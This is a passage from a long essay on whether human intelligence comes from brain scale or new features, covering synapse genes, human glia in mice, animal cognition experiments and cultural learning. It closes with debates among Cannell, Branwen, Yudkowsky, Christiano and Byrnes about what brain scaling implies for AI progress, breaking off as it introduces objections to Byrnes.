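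These experiments are good evidence that the genes slow the maturation of human synapses, but they do not establish that slower maturation makes people better at learning. The usual argument is that slow-maturing circuits have more time to adapt to experience. People with too little SYNGAP1 have synapses that mature quickly, and they have learning difficulties, which fits this argument. But Gavin Rumbaugh, a neuroscientist who studies SYNGAP1, told Barker that its loss also disrupts the branching of dendrites, which he thought probably mattered more for circuits. The SRGAP2C mice do not settle the question either, because their synapses were both slower to mature and more numerous, and either change could have helped them learn. Vanderhaeghen and his collaborators plan to test directly whether slow development improves cognition.

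### Do synapses mature more slowly in all primates?

Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, found that synapses do not mature more slowly in macaques than in mice. This is evidence against slow synapse maturation being a general feature of long-lived, intelligent animals. They used electron microscopes to count synapses in tissue from 11 mice and 3 macaques of different ages. The table shows the average number of synapses on spines per micrometre of dendrite, for excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex.

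| Days after birth | Mouse | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 0.87 | – |
| 36 | 1.63 | – |
| 75 | – | 2.44 |
| 105 | 2.10 | – |
| 3,000 | – | 0.86 |

In both species, synapse density rose steeply over the first two or three months, then had fallen by day 523 in mice and by day 3,000 in the adult macaque. Wildenberg and colleagues concluded that excitatory synapses form and disappear on the same schedule in both, although a macaque lives many times longer. The number of inhibitory synapses on the cell body, however, fell by about two-thirds in macaques between day 75 and day 3,000 but did not fall in ageing mice.

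The macaque schedule is less certain than this suggests, because it comes from one animal at each of three ages. No animal was measured between day 75 and day 3,000, a gap of more than eight years, so the true peak could be well after day 75. The comparison also depends on counting from birth, because pregnancy lasts about three weeks in mice and five and a half months in macaques. Counted from conception, the highest densities in the table come at about 125 days in the mouse and 240 in the macaque. Synapse density would then seem to take about twice as long to peak in macaques, which is still a small difference for animals with such different lifespans.

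The macaque result contradicts the idea that synapses mature slowly in primates generally, but it does not conflict with the work on SRGAP2C. Neither mice nor macaques have the gene, so it should make humans differ from both animals, not make the animals differ from each other. Wildenberg and colleagues noted that the limited human data show a long delay in both the formation and the loss of synapses. *Characterizing synaptic protein development in human visual cortex* supports this with protein measurements. Several proteins that help to build synapses kept increasing through childhood, one of them until about age six.

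Wildenberg and colleagues, however, cite evidence that chimpanzee neurons develop much as human ones do, and suggest that the delay may date back to the two species' common ancestor, about 6.5 million years ago. SRGAP2C appeared millions of years later, so it could not have caused a delay in that ancestor. It might have lengthened an existing delay, or human neurons might have come to depend on it for a delay that originally had another cause. Counting synapses in young chimpanzees in the same way would show how much of the delay is unique to humans.

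Slow development by itself is a difference of degree. *Characterizing synaptic protein development in human visual cortex* found that a simple mathematical conversion could match the age of human synapses to that of rat synapses. Slow development fits the scaling view if a larger network simply takes longer to build and train, but it would support the difference view if slowly maturing synapses let a network of the same size learn things that a faster-maturing one cannot.

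### Human glia in mouse brains

SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C may also act outside neurons. Barker describes a 2024 preprint in which mouse microglia with the human genes matured more slowly, and the neurons around them had more spines. Other researchers have filled mouse brains with human glia. They mostly studied astrocytes, glia that surround synapses and help control how they work. Human astrocytes differ from those of rodents in shape and behaviour.

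In 2013 Han and colleagues, from the laboratories of Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman, gave mice transplants of human glial progenitors, the cells that develop into glia. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that the cells spread widely through the brain and mostly became astrocytes. They connected with the mouse's own astrocytes and blood vessels but kept human features. Each touched more synapses than a mouse astrocyte does, and chemical signals travelled through them faster. Synapses in these mice transmitted stronger signals and strengthened more after intense activity. Many neuroscientists consider this strengthening a basis of memory.

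The mice also learned better. Spitzer (2013), in a commentary on the experiment, lists three tasks:

- in fear conditioning, a mouse learns to expect a mild shock in a certain situation
- in the Barnes maze, it has to find the one hole that leads to shelter among many around the edge of a table
- in the object-location task, it has to notice that a familiar object has moved

Mice with human glia did better than untreated mice and mice that had received mouse glia. The comparison with mouse glia is more important because it makes the surgery or the additional cells an unlikely explanation. But no mice received glia from a monkey or another large animal, so astrocytes from any large-brained mammal could have the same benefit. Spitzer also left open exactly how the human cells produced the benefit.

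All the neurons in these animals were mouse neurons, and the treatment was not designed to add more. The result is therefore evidence that learning depends on something besides the number of neurons, but not that human neurons are special. Like the mice with SRGAP2C, these mice became better at things ordinary mice can already do.

A later experiment used a similar transplant but did not repeat the key comparison. Jäntti, Oksanen and colleagues (2022), in *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, injected human glial progenitors into 86 newborn mice. Some of the cells carried a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease, and others were the same cells without it. The researchers tested the mice at 8, 12 and 16 months, including in a pool where the mice had to remember the position of a hidden platform. They found no significant differences until 16 months,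 when males with the mutant glia learned and remembered the platform's position better than males with healthy human glia.

It would be strange if a mutation that destroys memory in people improved it in mice. Healthy human glia may instead hinder an old mouse, and the mutant cells may hinder it less. The mutant cells had also settled less densely in one part of the cortex, so those mice may have done better simply because they had fewer human cells there. Comparing two kinds of human glia cannot distinguish a benefit from a smaller harm. That would require a group of equally old mice with transplanted mouse glia, like the one Han and colleagues used.

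## What comparisons of behaviour show

Psychologists have given people and animals the same problems to find out whether people have abilities that other animals lack entirely, or are only better at what other animals also do. An entirely new ability would suggest that there is something new in the human brain, while more neurons of the usual kind might be enough to explain a difference of degree.

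Charles Darwin took the second view in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He accepted that the gap was immense. An ape might plan a raid on a garden or crack nuts with a stone, he wrote, but it could not conceive of shaping the stone into a tool. He still held that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, curiosity, imitation and reason all exist in other animals in some form. He suspected that abstract thought, if it was unique to humans, was a by-product of other advanced faculties, which people owed mainly to the long use of language.

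### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as which of two rivals usually wins a fight. In their view, only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, which requires comparing the roles things play and ignoring their appearance. Penn and colleagues think people need this ability to use grammar, explain events by hidden causes such as gravity, and understand other people's beliefs.

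The usual animal test is relational matching. An animal that sees two identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons with larger sets. Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks. One measure of variety is entropy, which for a set of k equally common icons is

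entropy = log2 k.

Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 for sixteen identical icons and 4 for sixteen different ones. For two icons it is 0 if they are identical and only 1 if they differ, so an animal that relies on variety should find pairs harder. In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the task with sets of 16. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did no better than chance when the two icons differed, but they still did better than chance when the icons were identical, since the entropy was still 0.

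This is good evidence about how those baboons solved the task, but results from rhesus monkeys are harder to explain. In a reply published with the article, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming described monkeys that could tell pairs of identical items from pairs of different items but failed relational matching over thousands of trials. If judging variety were enough for matching, these monkeys should have succeeded. Penn and colleagues answered that matching might demand more processing, which is possible but makes their explanation harder to test.

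The main evidence that an animal can draw analogies comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who seemed to judge that a padlock is to a key as a can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated that result. When researchers later tested her on analogies between shapes, she turned out to be counting changes, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling.

Another test uses a clear tube with food inside and a hole partway along, above a small cup. The animal has to push the food out with a stick without dropping it down the hole. One of four capuchin monkeys learned this, after about 90 trials. Three of seven adult chimpanzees also learned it. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the hole was on top and harmless, the successful animals still avoided it. Three-year-old children solve the original problem within a few trials.

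An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, however, so continuing to avoid it is weak evidence of misunderstanding. A later experiment with rooks was fairer because each tube had two holes, only one of which trapped the food. Seven of eight rooks learned the task, and one of them also solved two new versions in which the familiar visual cues no longer helped. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton replied that this bird made no errors on one new version and was 90 per cent correct on the other. One bird's results are limited evidence, but a single real exception is enough to disprove a claim that no animal can do something.

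Penn and colleagues' disagreement with Darwin is narrower than their title suggests. They say that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree, and that the gap they describe is between living species. But they do not expect brain size to explain that gap, based on their work with LISA, a computer model of analogy that Holyoak helped to design. To represent "John loves Mary", a network has to keep track of who plays which role and still be able to swap the names. LISA needed special mechanisms to do this, so they concluded that the ability is unlikely to be a by-product of a larger brain. The difficulty of building an ability into one model is weak evidence about how evolution produced it.

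### Language, memory and missing relatives

Several of the published replies accepted the gap but explained it differently. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie thought that language was as important as any inborn ability. Three-year-olds respond at random in relational matching, but do far better when an experimenter names the relation, for example as "double". In one study of five chimpanzees, only the four with earlier training in symbols passed. But only one chimpanzee lacked that training, and the orangutans and gorilla passed without it.

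*Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) likewise asked whether external symbol systems produce the gap. Penn and colleagues had already cited a man who lost his grammar and most of his vocabulary through brain damage, yet still managed the family finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and beliefs. Gentner and Christie replied that such a person had learned the concepts through language before losing it. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional language are a better test. In Turkey, such children invented their own signs but did worse than hearing children on a task that required them to match positions in two arrays.

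Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2008) proposed that the critical difference is the ability, in working memory, to link items to positions in a structure and then rearrange the links. This ability could come from a new mechanism or from more of an old one. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributed the apparent break to extinction, since all our closest relatives have died out. Penn and colleagues agreed that there would be no gap if every species that ever lived were still alive. A wide gap between living species could therefore have resulted from either small or large evolutionary steps.

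Allen Gardner, who raised chimpanzees in homelike conditions and taught them signs, doubted the comparisons themselves. He recalled Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by choosing numbered cards. When her trainer thought of a wrong answer, Basso chose it, because she was following his gaze. Gardner argued that experimenters in modern studies often stay in view and could give similar hints, and that caged chimpanzees are a poor match for children from ordinary homes.

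### More capacity instead of a new faculty

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose that evolution increased a general capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject explanations of human intelligence based on any single special faculty, including relational reasoning. They argue that a faculty for grammar would not explain tool use, and that a faculty for understanding minds would not explain mathematics.

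Their main evidence is that people also outperform other animals on tasks that need no grammar, analogy or insight into other minds. In one such task, food is hidden under the odd one out of three objects. Children aged three to five reached 90 per cent correct after 203 trials on average, chimpanzees after 2,208 and monkeys after 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. People also memorise pictures faster. They can learn more than 2,500 in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. Baboons reproduced a sequence of locations reliably above chance only when it had three or four items, while people did so with up to six.

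Chimpanzees and people differ only slightly on some tasks. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember where five numerals had briefly appeared on a screen about as well as people could. With six numerals, the chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and the people scored 80 per cent. One would expect this if the species differ in degree, although the people had not had a year of practice.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also use evidence from children, whose abilities can be compared across ages within a single species. They say children can combine two elements in a rule at about age two, three elements at about five and four at about eleven. Among children aged three to five, the number of relations a child could handle accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related differences in understanding that someone else can hold a false belief.

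Their biological explanation is less convincing than their behavioural evidence. They attribute the extra capacity to more densely packed neurons, but Sherwood and colleagues found that neuron density is lower in primates with larger brains. The total number of neurons would fit the theory better. The theory is also hard to test because, as they acknowledge, capacity is hard to measure across tasks.

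### How one more item can make a new rule learnable

A small increase in memory can make it possible to learn a new rule. For example, a game might use four-letter sequences that win if the last letter matches the first, so KRTK wins and KRTM loses. The letters change every time, and the middle two never match each other or the ends.

A player who can remember only the latest three letters sees RTK at the end of the winning sequence and RTM at the end of the losing one. Both endings consist of three different letters, and no particular letter is a clue, so this player will be right half the time, however long the training lasts. A player who remembers four letters can compare the first with the last and be right every time. Their memories differ by one item, but an observer would say that only the second player understands the rule.

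Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly point out that nobody can see the repetition in ABAB from AB or ABA alone. They also ran a computer model that looked for rules shorter than the sequences those rules described. With fewer than four or five items there was usually no shorter rule, so a learner could do no better than memorise the sequence.

A player with a small memory could also win the letter game by knowing that only the first and last letters matter, since it would then need to remember just two. An animal might therefore fail because it remembers too little or because it does not know what to remember, and researchers could not tell which from the scores alone.

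Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n) with the length n of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of memory states could recognise. A run of As followed by an equal run of Bs is not such a pattern, because the machine would have to keep a count that has no upper limit. The theorem is an example of a sudden change in ability, but the change depends on how memory grows with the input. Monkeys and people both have a fixed amount of memory, so the theorem does not distinguish between them.

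### Memory for the order of events

In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) looked for the difference between humans and other animals at an earlier stage, in how animals record what happens to them. They collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell one short sequence from others, such as a red light followed by a green one from a green light followed by a red one. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to distinguish two sequences.

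People learned to distinguish sequences much faster than pigeons or macaques did. Pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85 per cent correct in distinguishing AB from AA, BB and BA, whereas people passed 95 per cent within 25. In another study, macaques reached 70 per cent after 400 trials per sequence, and people reached 90 per cent after 30.

To explain the animals' difficulty, Ghirlanda and colleagues proposed that they do not store order at all. Each stimulus leaves a trace, whose strength m changes as

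rate of change of m = r_up × (1 − m) while the stimulus is present

rate of change of m = −r_down × m while it is absent.

An animal then has to tell sequences apart by how strong the traces are at the end. Suppose a trace rises halfway to its maximum of 1 during one stimulus and loses three-quarters of its strength during the next. The table shows the strengths of the two traces after each sequence and their distance from the result for AB, with the two strengths treated as coordinates on a graph.

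| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

The model predicts that BB will be the hardest to tell from AB, and AA the easiest. Animals show this order of difficulty, while people find the three about equally easy. The model's predictions were off by an average of only 5.9 percentage points across 68 data sets.

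If people store order and other animals have only fading traces, that could be a difference of kind. It would also fit poorly with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, which predicts that monkeys should learn sequences faster than rats or pigeons. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed between the animal species, although the species faced different tasks, which could have hidden a difference. Apes seem to have the same difficulty with order. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), five people averaged 79 per cent correct after about 22 trials, while bonobos had not learned the same kind of discrimination after 2,400.

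Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that animals do badly at remembering sequences of coloured lights because the order means nothing to them. They used an opaque tube on top of a box. If the experimenter put in a paper towel and then food, the towel kept the food in the tube, but if the food went in first, it dropped into the box out of reach. The participant chose between the tube and a smaller reward. In a second version, the food came from a separate container, so the order predicted the reward without causing it.

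People did better when the order had a causal effect. The chimpanzee results are inconclusive because none of the animals passed within the planned 300 trials, though one passed after 324. Only two reached the test in the second version, and neither finished it. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), a group that included Enquist, replied that the results support the sequence hypothesis.

The most informative result is that children found the version without a causal link difficult until they were 10 or 11. Much younger children use word order when they speak, so they can represent order. The difficulty must come from something else in the task, such as working out that order matters or resisting the food they have just seen. Some of the animals' difficulty could have the same cause.

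### Nested sequences and larger brains

Language requires putting one phrase inside another, and some linguists consider this the defining human ability. A simple version uses two pairs of symbols, one inside the other, like nested brackets. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, researchers taught such sequences to adults from an Indigenous Amazonian group, American adults and children, and macaques, then tested them with new combinations. All the human groups tended to nest the new symbols, and children with better working memory did so more often. Macaques did so only after additional training. Crows later performed at least as well as macaques.

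These results favour a difference of degree between people and other animals, at least for one level of nesting. People also reach a limit quickly, and most readers will struggle to follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed." But nesting one pair inside another is much simpler than using a language, and an animal might succeed by reversing a short list.

Macaques can nest symbols even though they have trouble telling short sequences apart. *Sequences and animal intelligence* distinguishes sequences that animals perceive from sequences of actions that they perform, which may explain the difference. In the nesting task, participants touched symbols on a screen in order, so success did not depend on remembering stimuli that were no longer present.

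Other researchers have tested whether performance rises with brain size. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues pooled results from many kinds of test and found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of performance among non-human primates. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched the experimenter move it to another and had to resist searching the first. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body.

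This fits the scaling view, but self-control is only one ability, and many things other than the number of neurons also increase with brain size. A trend among animals without language also does not predict that a human-sized brain will have language.

### What culture adds

Adults in these experiments have spent years learning words, numbers and games from other people. Joseph Henrich, a professor of biological anthropology at Harvard, thinks this learning explains most of human ability. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports that he attributes human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) also attributes it to this sharing, which it contrasts with "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy went further, arguing that a child who grew up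 alone on a desert island would think much like an ape.

Culture can multiply a small biological difference. Suppose each generation retains a share s of what the previous one knew and adds ten discoveries of its own. Knowledge then levels off at

10 / (1 − s).

A group with s at 0.9 ends up with 100 pieces of knowledge, and one with s at 0.99 ends up with 1,000, although members of the second group are only a tenth better at learning from their elders. An observer comparing individuals from the two groups might conclude that one species was ten times as clever.

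In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues, including Tomasello, tried to measure children's abilities before culture had had most of its effect on them. They gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden rewards and judging quantities, children and chimpanzees both scored about 68 per cent and orangutans about 59 per cent. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes about half that.

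The researchers concluded that humans have specialised abilities for learning from others, which give them access to their culture's knowledge. The equal scores on the physical tests are also evidence against a large general advantage in capacity at age two. But the social tests used human demonstrators, with whom children have far more experience. Gardner singled out this study as one in which the testers were in full view and could have given hints.

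An ape raised among people still does not match a human's abilities. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a child and a bonobo who both learned from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing at about age two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood the difference between putting water in the coke and coke in the water, but had trouble with requests for two things at once, such as peas and sweet potatoes. Explanations based on culture must therefore still include a biological difference, either in the motivation to learn from others or in how much an individual can learn.

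### Why behaviour cannot settle the question about synapses

A difference in ability can be much larger than the difference in the brain that causes it. For example, a task might have 20 steps and fail if any of them goes wrong. An animal that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish the task in about 1 attempt in 100 (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). An animal that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish it in more than a third of attempts (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A researcher who tested only the whole task might conclude that the second animal has the ability and the first lacks it.

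We could not tell from the scores where the improvement came from. A brain might perform each step more reliably because it is larger and averages the signals of more neurons, or, without being larger, because its synapses fail less often, like those of the human connections that Molnár and colleagues recorded. The scaling view and the difference view could both explain the same behaviour. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is about capacity, and it could be correct whether the extra capacity comes from more cells or from better ones. If Penn and colleagues are right about relational reasoning, the ability might still depend on ordinary neurons in a larger or differently connected network.

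Conversely, a difference between synapses or cells may have no effect on behaviour. For example, the lower firing threshold of human fast-spiking interneurons mostly makes up for their slower response. An experimenter who measured only how quickly the circuit reacted could miss the difference.

Researchers can rule out some explanations of an ability by combining evidence from behaviour and anatomy. Crows can learn nested sequences, so that ability requires neither a six-layered cortex nor any feature found only in human synapses. This reasoning does not work for abilities that only humans have. No living animal combines a human number of cortical neurons with a rat's synapses and a human upbringing, so nobody can observe what such an animal could do.

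## Arguments from brain scaling to machine intelligence

Some AI researchers and writers treat the human brain as a precedent for what happens when a learning system grows. Their argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.
2. Evolution had too little time to redesign it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.
3. Human ability therefore came from scale and learning, not from a new design.
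4. Enlarging a general learning system may therefore produce similar abilities in a machine.

Cell counts are good evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain in its number of neurons, but they don't measure its circuits. One objection on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, was that anyone who measures a brain only by its neurons and energy use will find it remarkable only for its size. Other measurements suggest that the human brain departs from the primate pattern in some ways. For example, human layer 5 neurons have fewer ion channels than their size predicts, while those of marmosets and macaques match that prediction.

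Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6.5 million years ago, or about 260,000 generations of 25 years. That is probably too short for many new parts to evolve, but long enough for a few changes with wide effects. For example, the gene SRGAP2C appeared within that time and alters synapses across the cortex.

Even if evolution did not redesign the human brain, it is hard to say how much of human ability came from scale. A human brain has more neurons than a chimpanzee's, but people also have longer childhoods and learn from a much richer culture. Mice with SRGAP2C or with human glia learned better without additional neurons, so small biological changes can also improve learning. The last step of the argument is about machines, and findings about brains cannot establish it alone.

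### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell published an early version of the argument on LessWrong in June 2015, according to *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post by Vast, the company he founded. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he opposed the view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a task such as recognising faces. He proposed that people learn nearly all of these programs, and that the genome supplies only a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout of the brain and a few simple circuits.

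One of his reasons was that the genome is too small to describe an adult brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can carry 2 bits of information. With 16.3 billion neurons and 15,000 synapses per neuron, the cortex has about 245 trillion synapses, so the genome has one bit for every

245 trillion / 6 billion ≈ 40,000 synapses.

The genome must therefore contain rules for building the brain, not a list of connections. But the details need not be learned. As one reader replied to Cannell, some mammals can do complex things as soon as they are born.

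Cannell's main experimental evidence was a 2000 study in which Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The cells there came to respond to visual features much as cells in visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with this area, although not as well as with normal visual cortex. Cannell also cited blind people who navigate by listening to echoes, which they process largely in what is normally visual cortex.

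The same reader objected that brain areas specialise in much the same way in different people and even in different species, and that damage to one area can cause a specific problem, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell answered that damage to an area would also destroy whatever the person had learned there. This is a fair reply about damage, but it does not explain why the specialised areas are in much the same places in different people. Consistent wiring from the senses or innate differences between areas could explain that.

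The ferret experiment is good evidence that cortex can take on new tasks, but it doesn't show what makes people different, because ferrets have this flexibility too. Cannell therefore needed another explanation for the gap between humans and other animals, and in later exchanges on LessWrong he said it was language.

He estimated that a human brain gets perhaps ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's, because it is three times as large, takes twice as long to develop, and gains a little more from changes in its architecture. Size and development time together give a factor of 6, so the architecture would have to contribute a factor of about 1.7. That is more than he suggested elsewhere in the same discussions, where he maintained that the human brain has no architectural advance worth mentioning except its scale.

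Cannell thinks the larger difference is in what the brain learns from. A chimpanzee learns mostly from its own life, while a person also learns through language from the discoveries of many earlier people. The experience available to each person therefore grows with the population. Cannell considers this a transition that happens only once, and AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from it.

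When another forum member told Cannell about the mice with human glia, he said he would not have predicted the result, but he wondered whether the researchers had chosen favourable tests and whether the faster learning used more energy. The experiment is a problem for his statement about architecture only if the glia do more than adjust quantities such as the speed of learning, which nobody has shown.

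### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, based his version of the argument on artificial neural networks. He wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (numbers set during training), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

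Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design they can enlarge and apply to almost anything, bigger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour without anyone designing it. He described powerful networks as scaled-up weak ones and compared them to human brains, which look much like scaled-up primate brains.

He also suggested how this could work. Memorising the answers to a few sums is easier for a network than learning to add. But if its training includes enough different sums, memorising them all takes more capacity than a general method does, so the network learns the general method instead. A small network, or one with too little data, never learns it.

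The evidence for artificial networks includes a measured curve. GPT-3's developers found that its prediction error L fell with the amount of computation C used in training, roughly as

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

where C is in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give about 1.24, or 28 per cent less. Branwen wrote that he did not know what new abilities such an improvement would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

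Nobody has a curve like this for brains. To draw one, researchers would have to test animals that had grown up in the same way and whose brains differed only in size. Comparisons between primate species come closest, but the species also differ in their senses, hands and social lives.

Branwen suggested why a small average improvement could matter a great deal. When a language model learns to use "he" and "she" correctly, its average error falls by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice its earlier mistakes. He thought large human brains might be useful for a similar reason. Chimpanzees manage most everyday activities about as well as people do, so the benefit may come mainly from rare decisions with serious consequences. This would explain how gradual improvement can look like a new faculty, but Branwen had no measurements from apes to test this idea.

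### Is a rat's brain enough?

Branwen contrasted his view with the view he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. As he described it in 2020, DeepMind expected to have to find the brain's algorithms one by one, but did not think anything fundamental separated people from rodents. On this view, once researchers had a rat-level system, a human-level one would be "just more so".

A LessWrong commenter took this further and suggested that a rat's brain may already contain every basic insight needed for human intelligence. On this view, evolution had to solve many practical problems to get from rats to people, such as growing more blood vessels to supply oxygen and preventing brain cancer. A programmer could enlarge a program without facing these problems, by changing one number and perhaps buying more processors.

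The cell counts give this idea some support. By the rodent scaling rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 29 kilograms. That size would be a serious obstacle for an animal but not for a computer, which does not have to fit inside a skull. Evolution may therefore have needed the primate design to pack neurons more tightly rather than to produce a new way of thinking.

But rats and people do not have all the same parts. Rats seem to lack double bouquet cells, and mice have a much smaller network of interneurons that inhibit other interneurons than people do. Nobody knows whether these parts reflect a basic insight in the brain's design or merely help a larger cortex work properly. The rat's lineage also split from ours long before the chimpanzee's did, so the argument that evolution lacked time is much weaker for rats than for chimpanzees.

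Elephants are a poor test of what a scaled-up brain with a human number of cortical neurons could do. One forum member pointed out that they have had large brains for about 20 million years without inventing technology, which might mean that their brain design gains little from size. However, the elephant cortex appears to have only about a third as many neurons as the human cortex.

### The gap between apes and humans

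People who agree about the facts of human evolution can still disagree about what those facts suggest for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the human case is a warning. A brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with mostly the same parts, was enough to take one species from cracking nuts to landing on the Moon. If such a small change had such a large effect, a small improvement to an AI system might too, and its developers might have little time to prepare.

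*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) summarises "foom", the scenario that Yudkowsky is best known for. A small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Cannell's critique, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines foom more narrowly, as a rise from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours.

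In a 2018 essay on how quickly AI might advance, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture, so it would not be surprising if a few simple changes made an ape much better at them. Once these abilities began to help our ancestors survive, selection favoured them and progress was fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version of a system useful, so they should find the simple improvements early. A weaker version of each ability should therefore appear before a powerful one.

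In the earlier example of cultural knowledge, a group that keeps a share s of what its elders knew and adds ten discoveries per generation ends up with 10/(1 − s) pieces of knowledge. Animals with little to teach gain almost nothing from a higher s, so evolution may leave it low for millions of years. By contrast, a company that could measure s would try to raise it from the start. It would see the total double from 100 to 200 as s rose from 0.9 to 0.95, and double again at 0.975.

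Christiano's argument is convincing where developers can measure the ability they want, but weaker where an ability appears as a by-product. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and the model also became able to learn new tasks from examples. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted when that ability would appear. Once a model exists, developers can test for such abilities and deliberately improve them, but the first appearance may still surprise them. The dispute therefore depends partly on how far an ability can develop before anyone thinks to test for it.

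The ape–human gap is also a doubtful example of a jump. It looks abrupt because the species in between are extinct. Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion neurons, about midway between a gorilla and a modern human, and early humans made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone built a city. Yudkowsky could reply that two million years is short by evolutionary standards. But a forecast based on that would require knowing how many years of evolution correspond to a year of AI research, and there is no agreed conversion.

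Cannell's account of language leads to a third position. If the great change was that people began to learn from one another's discoveries, AI will not repeat it, because language models start with a large part of what humanity has written. In one exchange, someone objected that a single human would do far better at science than a crowd of chimpanzees working together at high speed, so by analogy a single AI three times the size of a human brain might outdo a crowd of human-sized ones. Cannell answered that the human's advantage came mostly from language and the culture behind it, so the comparison does not show what tripling the size of a brain would do by itself.

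### Byrnes's undiscovered learning method

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, accepts most of the same claims about the brain as Branwen but expects a different route to human-level AI. He thinks that the cortex starts out more or less random and learns everything by one method, and that this method is the main source of human intelligence. The method must be compact, because the genome is small. It must also be very general, because people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design as their ancestors on the savannah, who needed none of these.

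He thinks no one has discovered this method yet. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If someone finds the right one, he expects sudden progress, partly because researchers could then quickly use the enormous literature on the details of the brain. He guesses that a human-level system could learn and run on a single gaming graphics card.

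Branwen and Byrnes can both be right about the brain because it is an ambiguous precedent for machine intelligence. If human brains are scaled-up primate brains, then enlarging the primate design worked. That is an encouraging sign for enlarging today's artificial networks only if they resemble the primate design in the ways that matter. Byrnes thinks they do not.

His case depends on the cortex learning by the same method everywhere, which is different from having the same structure everywhere. The evidence against identical modules is fairly strong, but areas with different structures could still share a learning method, and the experiments on rewired ferrets suggest that at least two areas do. Nobody has measured how synapses change during learning in enough areas to check.

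His critics raised several objections:

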